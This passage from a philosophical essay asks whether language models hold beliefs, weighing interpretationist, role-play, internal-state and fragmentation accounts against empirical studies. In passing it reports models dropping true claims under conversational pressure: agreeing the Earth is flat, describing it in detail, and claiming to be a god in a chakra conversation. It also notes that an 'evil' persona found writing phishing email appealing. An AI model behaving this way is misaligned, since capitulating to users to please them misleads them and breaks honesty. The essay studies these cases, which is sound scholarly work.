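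The study estimated z from a model's answers to one kind of prompt, then used it to predict the model's answers to the other kind. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. In the best models, the answer to a single request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

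Some of the decisions came in three versions that are equivalent for someone who cares only about the average result. In one set, the model was told to act if the probability was above one third, offered a bet that would win two points or lose one, or told that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described a bet. This framing effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

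That seems to conflict with GPT-5 changing its recommendations between gain and loss wordings, but its beliefs may not have changed. Those prompts stated the odds, so the model may have represented the same odds each time and applied a different standard for recommending the action. Smolin and Wilder similarly say that caution about bets could be ordinary risk aversion.

Their test didn't include long conversations or social pressure, so it doesn't cover cases like those in Sokol and colleagues' study. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, argues that such cases make talk of belief unhelpful. He thinks that if a single instruction to act as a villain can invert a model's apparent beliefs, we are describing a prediction about the context, not a psychological state.

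An interpretationist can reply that the instruction may change the model's apparent aims but not its beliefs. A villain who wants to send a traveller to the wrong station has to know which station is right, so if the model reliably picks wrong stations, we can still explain its behaviour by assuming that it knows the right one. This reply works less well for the chakra conversation, where the model's claims seemed sincere in context and its internal factuality score reversed along with them.

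The standard may also be too easy to meet. A simple calculator that estimates a patient's risk and applies fixed thresholds would pass Smolin and Wilder's test on kidney disease. Some interpretationists would accept that the calculator has a very limited sort of belief. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute by speaking of "quasi-beliefs", which a system has if we can interpret its behaviour as showing the belief, whether or not it really has one. As Congdon notes, Chalmers accepts that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of a flat. He also thinks that models can have many quasi-beliefs despite being inconsistent on some subjects, because a core of consistent behaviour is enough. Quasi-beliefs are useful for describing what a model will do, but they leave open whether its stated views are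 really beliefs.

### Views that belong to a character

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 that we think of a chatbot's output as role play. The model produces text that suits a character, and any views in the text are the character's. Shanahan's *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes the model as a simulator that generates a set of characters "in superposition". Early in a conversation, the text fits many possible speakers, and each new line rules some out.

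On this account, we would expect a model's stated views to change with context. In one of Sokol and colleagues' transcripts, a DeepSeek model agreed that the Earth is flat after the conversation had become something like an intimate scene about trust. In another, GPT-4o went on to describe the flat Earth in detail, with ships fading into the haze. Both replies look like continuations of a scene. Sokol and colleagues excluded openly hypothetical replies, but they accept that they couldn't rule out cases where the model was pretending without saying so.

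Shanahan has other reasons for caution. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he argued that a simple question-answering system doesn't, properly speaking, have beliefs, because it can't use the words "true" and "false" in all the ways people do. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) gives the example of checking whether a pot is full of water, which a person can do by looking but a program that only exchanges text can't. Shanahan says less caution is needed as systems gain cameras, web access, the ability to run code or a robot body. Many current models already search the web and run programs, so by Shanahan's standard it's more reasonable to speak of their beliefs than it was in 2022.

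The role-play account also leaves open whether the character has beliefs. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that it may have them. They start with a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum a servile bard. Roberta's and Callum's beliefs and intentions explain everything their characters do, so we don't need to count the queen and the bard as two more minds, even though we could predict much of the game by attributing beliefs to them.

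Keeling and Street think a chatbot's character may be harder to leave out of an explanation of a conversation than Wilson, the volleyball that the castaway Chuck talks to in the film *Cast Away*. Chuck's mind explains that whole exchange because Wilson contributes nothing, whereas a chatbot's character does contribute. Predicting its replies from the numbers inside the model would be hopelessly complicated, but attributing beliefs and desires to the character works well. On an interpretationist view, having a mind requires only that such attributions work well. Keeling and Street claim that the character plausibly has beliefs if interpretationism is true, but they don't claim to have proved interpretationism.

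Their game comparison suggests a way to test the role-play account. Roberta's own beliefs show when she steps out of character, for example to correct someone about the rules. If models resemble her, something should stay the same across the roles they play. The evidence on this is mixed. A truth probe hardly moved when Llama 3.3 70B played historical figures, as though the model were only acting, but Lampinen and colleagues found reversals on the subject of a conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes similar evidence about preferences. In one experiment, a direction marked writing a phishing email as unappealing when the model was the ordinary assistant, but as appealing when it took on an "evil" character. If results like these are typical, the comparison with an actor fails, because the model may have no views separate from those of the role.

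### Belief as an internal state

A third account starts from the inside of the model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: on subjects where the model should know the answers, the state usually marks true claims as true.
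- Coherence: it treats logically related claims consistently, and rewording a claim without changing its meaning doesn't change the result.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state works across subjects, from cities to arithmetic.
- Use: the model relies on the state in working out what to write.

Each condition rules out cases that the others might allow. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a probe that identified true statements with more than 80% accuracy. When they added statements containing "not", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe met the first condition on its original data but failed the second. Coherence isn't enough either, because "most Westerners believe this" may be just as consistent across a set of claims as "this is true".

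To test for use, they suggest an experiment in which a model chooses between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. Researchers would change the internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it marked the claim as false. If the model then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence that it had been using the claim.

Context dependence matters more on this account than on interpretationism. If rewording a question changes the internal state as well as the answer, the state isn't coherent. A direction that reverses on some subjects isn't uniform, and Herrmann and Levinstein count such a reversal as a different way of storing truth. The factuality direction in Gemma therefore looks like a poor candidate for belief after the conversations about consciousness and chakras. Lampinen and colleagues also didn't show that the model uses this direction. The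 "belief in a concept" that Bigelow and colleagues attribute to a model is further from meeting the conditions, since it concerns which task or personality applies and nobody has located it inside a model.

But a probe may fail because the method is flawed, even if the model has the internal state the probe is meant to detect. In short tests, a probe trained on prompts that ask for wrong answers stayed accurate when a model played a role. Researchers might also find that reversals depend on something predictable, such as which character is speaking, and account for it in the method. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for such improvements because they tie uniformity to the best methods available. They also accept that a model might track truth in a piecemeal way, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single internal state for them.

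The conditions mostly concern belief at a single moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a belief should be during a conversation, though they suggest that some beliefs generally shouldn't change in response to new information. So their account doesn't yet settle whether a model has a belief about the Earth's shape if it represents the Earth as round at the first turn and flat at the tenth.

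Even a coherent and useful representation might not be a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that minds have other kinds of representation, and that beliefs differ from them in their standards of correctness. Someone who believes that the Earth is flat has made a mistake, but someone who supposes it for the sake of argument has not. Both may reason from the claim in the same way during the argument, so researchers would have to see what the person or model does afterwards to tell belief from supposition.

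### Beliefs divided into fragments

All three accounts so far work best for a believer whose views are consistent. The philosopher David Lewis doubted that people are like this, and used himself as an example in 1982. He had thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He relied on different beliefs in different situations and never used all three at once. Lewis concluded that his beliefs were divided into fragments, each of them consistent.

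Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo develop the idea by describing what a person believes relative to circumstances. Most people can say at once that "dreamt" is an English word that ends in "mt", but many get stuck when asked for an English word with that ending. They have the information for one purpose but not the other, so Elga and Rayo describe a person's state with a table that lists the information available in each set of circumstances.

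A table of this kind fits some of the findings about models well. GPT-4o, for example, often failed to correct loaded questions about a party's position even when it had answered every direct question about that position correctly. On the fragmentation account, GPT-4o had the information when asked directly but often not when a question assumed the opposite, and there may be nothing more to find out about whether it really knew the position. Context dependence is then a feature of how a model's beliefs are organised and isn't evidence against its having any.

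This tolerance is also the account's main weakness. If every prompt can have its own line in the table, any set of outputs will fit, even those of a program that answers at random. The table becomes informative when a few fragments predict many answers. In Smolin and Wilder's results, one number predicted the strongest models' answers to 16 prompts, so those prompts seem to draw on one fragment. Researchers could extend this check by adding loaded questions, role play and long debates, then counting how many separate numbers they need to predict the answers.

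People and models may also differ in how they repair contradictions. When Lewis put his three beliefs together, he decided instead that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east to south-west. The models in Sokol and colleagues' study responded to contradictions by giving up the well-supported claim and keeping a vague concession from earlier in the conversation. A model's repair also usually lasts only as long as the conversation.

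### How far people are comparable

People's answers also depend on wording, so wording effects alone can't show that models have no beliefs. Smolin and Wilder make this point about framing effects, mismatches between words and actions, and judgements that break the rules of probability. Students also made the safe choice less often when the options were worded as losses, and nobody concludes that students have no beliefs. An early study, *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), warns that strict definitions of belief can exclude many beliefs that people hold.

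The comparison answers only one objection, though. It doesn't show that models have beliefs, and it is weaker for some claims than for others. People's answers vary most on questions where they have no settled view or where two considerations conflict. It would be more surprising if many people withdrew 2 + 2 = 4 because a stranger had argued that nobody can know anything. But Sokol and colleagues didn't test people, so how many would do this is a guess. They predict that people would more often keep the claim while conceding the argument, and that those who did withdraw it would have more varied reasons.

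A study of beliefs would have to separate what people say from what they believe. Someone might agree that the Earth is flat just to end a conversation. We can usually tell what people believe from what they do later, such as booking a flight round the world. It's less obvious what later behavior would show what a model believes, because the model in the next conversation may not count as the same believer.

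### What would hold the belief

Suppose a model tells one user that street artists should perform without permits and tells another that they shouldn't. The model has contradicted itself if it is a single believer across conversations, but if each conversation has its own believer, the two believers disagree, as two people might.

Chalmers considers several candidates. The first is the model, meaning the design and weights shared by every conversation. He rejects it partly because the model doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different ones. The second is the hardware, but a service may send successive messages in one conversation to different data centres, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once. Chalmers chooses what he calls a thread, a series of processing steps in which each step receives the record of the conversation from the previous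 one. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* uses an online shopping cart to explain how something can persist without a fixed location. The shopper has one cart even though many computers may store it at different times.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversation partner is an illusion, because only the transcript connects one step with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries far more than the transcript does. In their best example, a Claude model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, it already had an internal state for "rabbit", which influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. A reader of the transcript at that point couldn't have known which rhyme was coming.

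The beliefs might instead belong to a character the model plays. This could explain why a model's views are fairly steady across ordinary conversations but change when it takes on a role. To test this idea, researchers need a way to tell when the same character is present. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study in which three models played 275 roles, from analyst to ghost. In one model, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles, though another needed 19. In all three, the main direction ran from roles like the usual helpful assistant to more fantastical ones. So characters seem to have some measurable structure. Beckmann and Butlin don't choose between the conversation and the character as the believer, and they allow that a believer could be a character within one conversation or one that appears in many.

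Smolin and Wilder tried to measure how much of a model's stated view depends on the model and how much on the conversation. They had two models reason about a case five separate times, and asked for a probability several times after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers about the same case depended on which line of reasoning preceded them. A model's answers in one line of reasoning helped to predict its decisions in another, but answers from the same line usually predicted them better. The experiment covered uncertain questions, and the share that depends on the conversation would presumably be much smaller for a question like what the capital of France is.

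Changing the weights can also produce a connected set of views that appears in many conversations. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) uses "core belief" in a different sense, taken from cognitive therapy, to mean a deep assumption about oneself, such as being worthless. Ten open models were trained only on short emotional reactions that such a belief would cause. Their answers about other things, such as rules for living and ways of coping, then shifted by 14 to 24 percentage points towards the belief. This is the kind of organising role that Sokol and colleagues were looking for, although the study didn't test whether the models would keep the new outlook under pressure.

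A model's beliefs may not all have the same holder. Its information about Madrid comes from its weights and is available in nearly every conversation, while what it has learned about a user's sister exists only in the conversation where the user mentioned her. If the claim to be a god belongs to anything, it belongs to the character that developed in the chakra conversation. So in the flat-Earth cases, the belief that the Earth is round may be gone from the conversation but still supported by the weights, since the model would start a new conversation treating the Earth as round.

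What counts as a change of mind also depends on what we take to hold the belief. Some products switch models partway through a conversation. Suppose the first model says that the artists should perform, and the second reads the transcript and says they shouldn't. Chalmers would say that one speaker has changed its view, while Beckmann and Butlin would say that a second speaker has taken over, because the new model builds its own internal states from the transcript and inherits none of the first model's.
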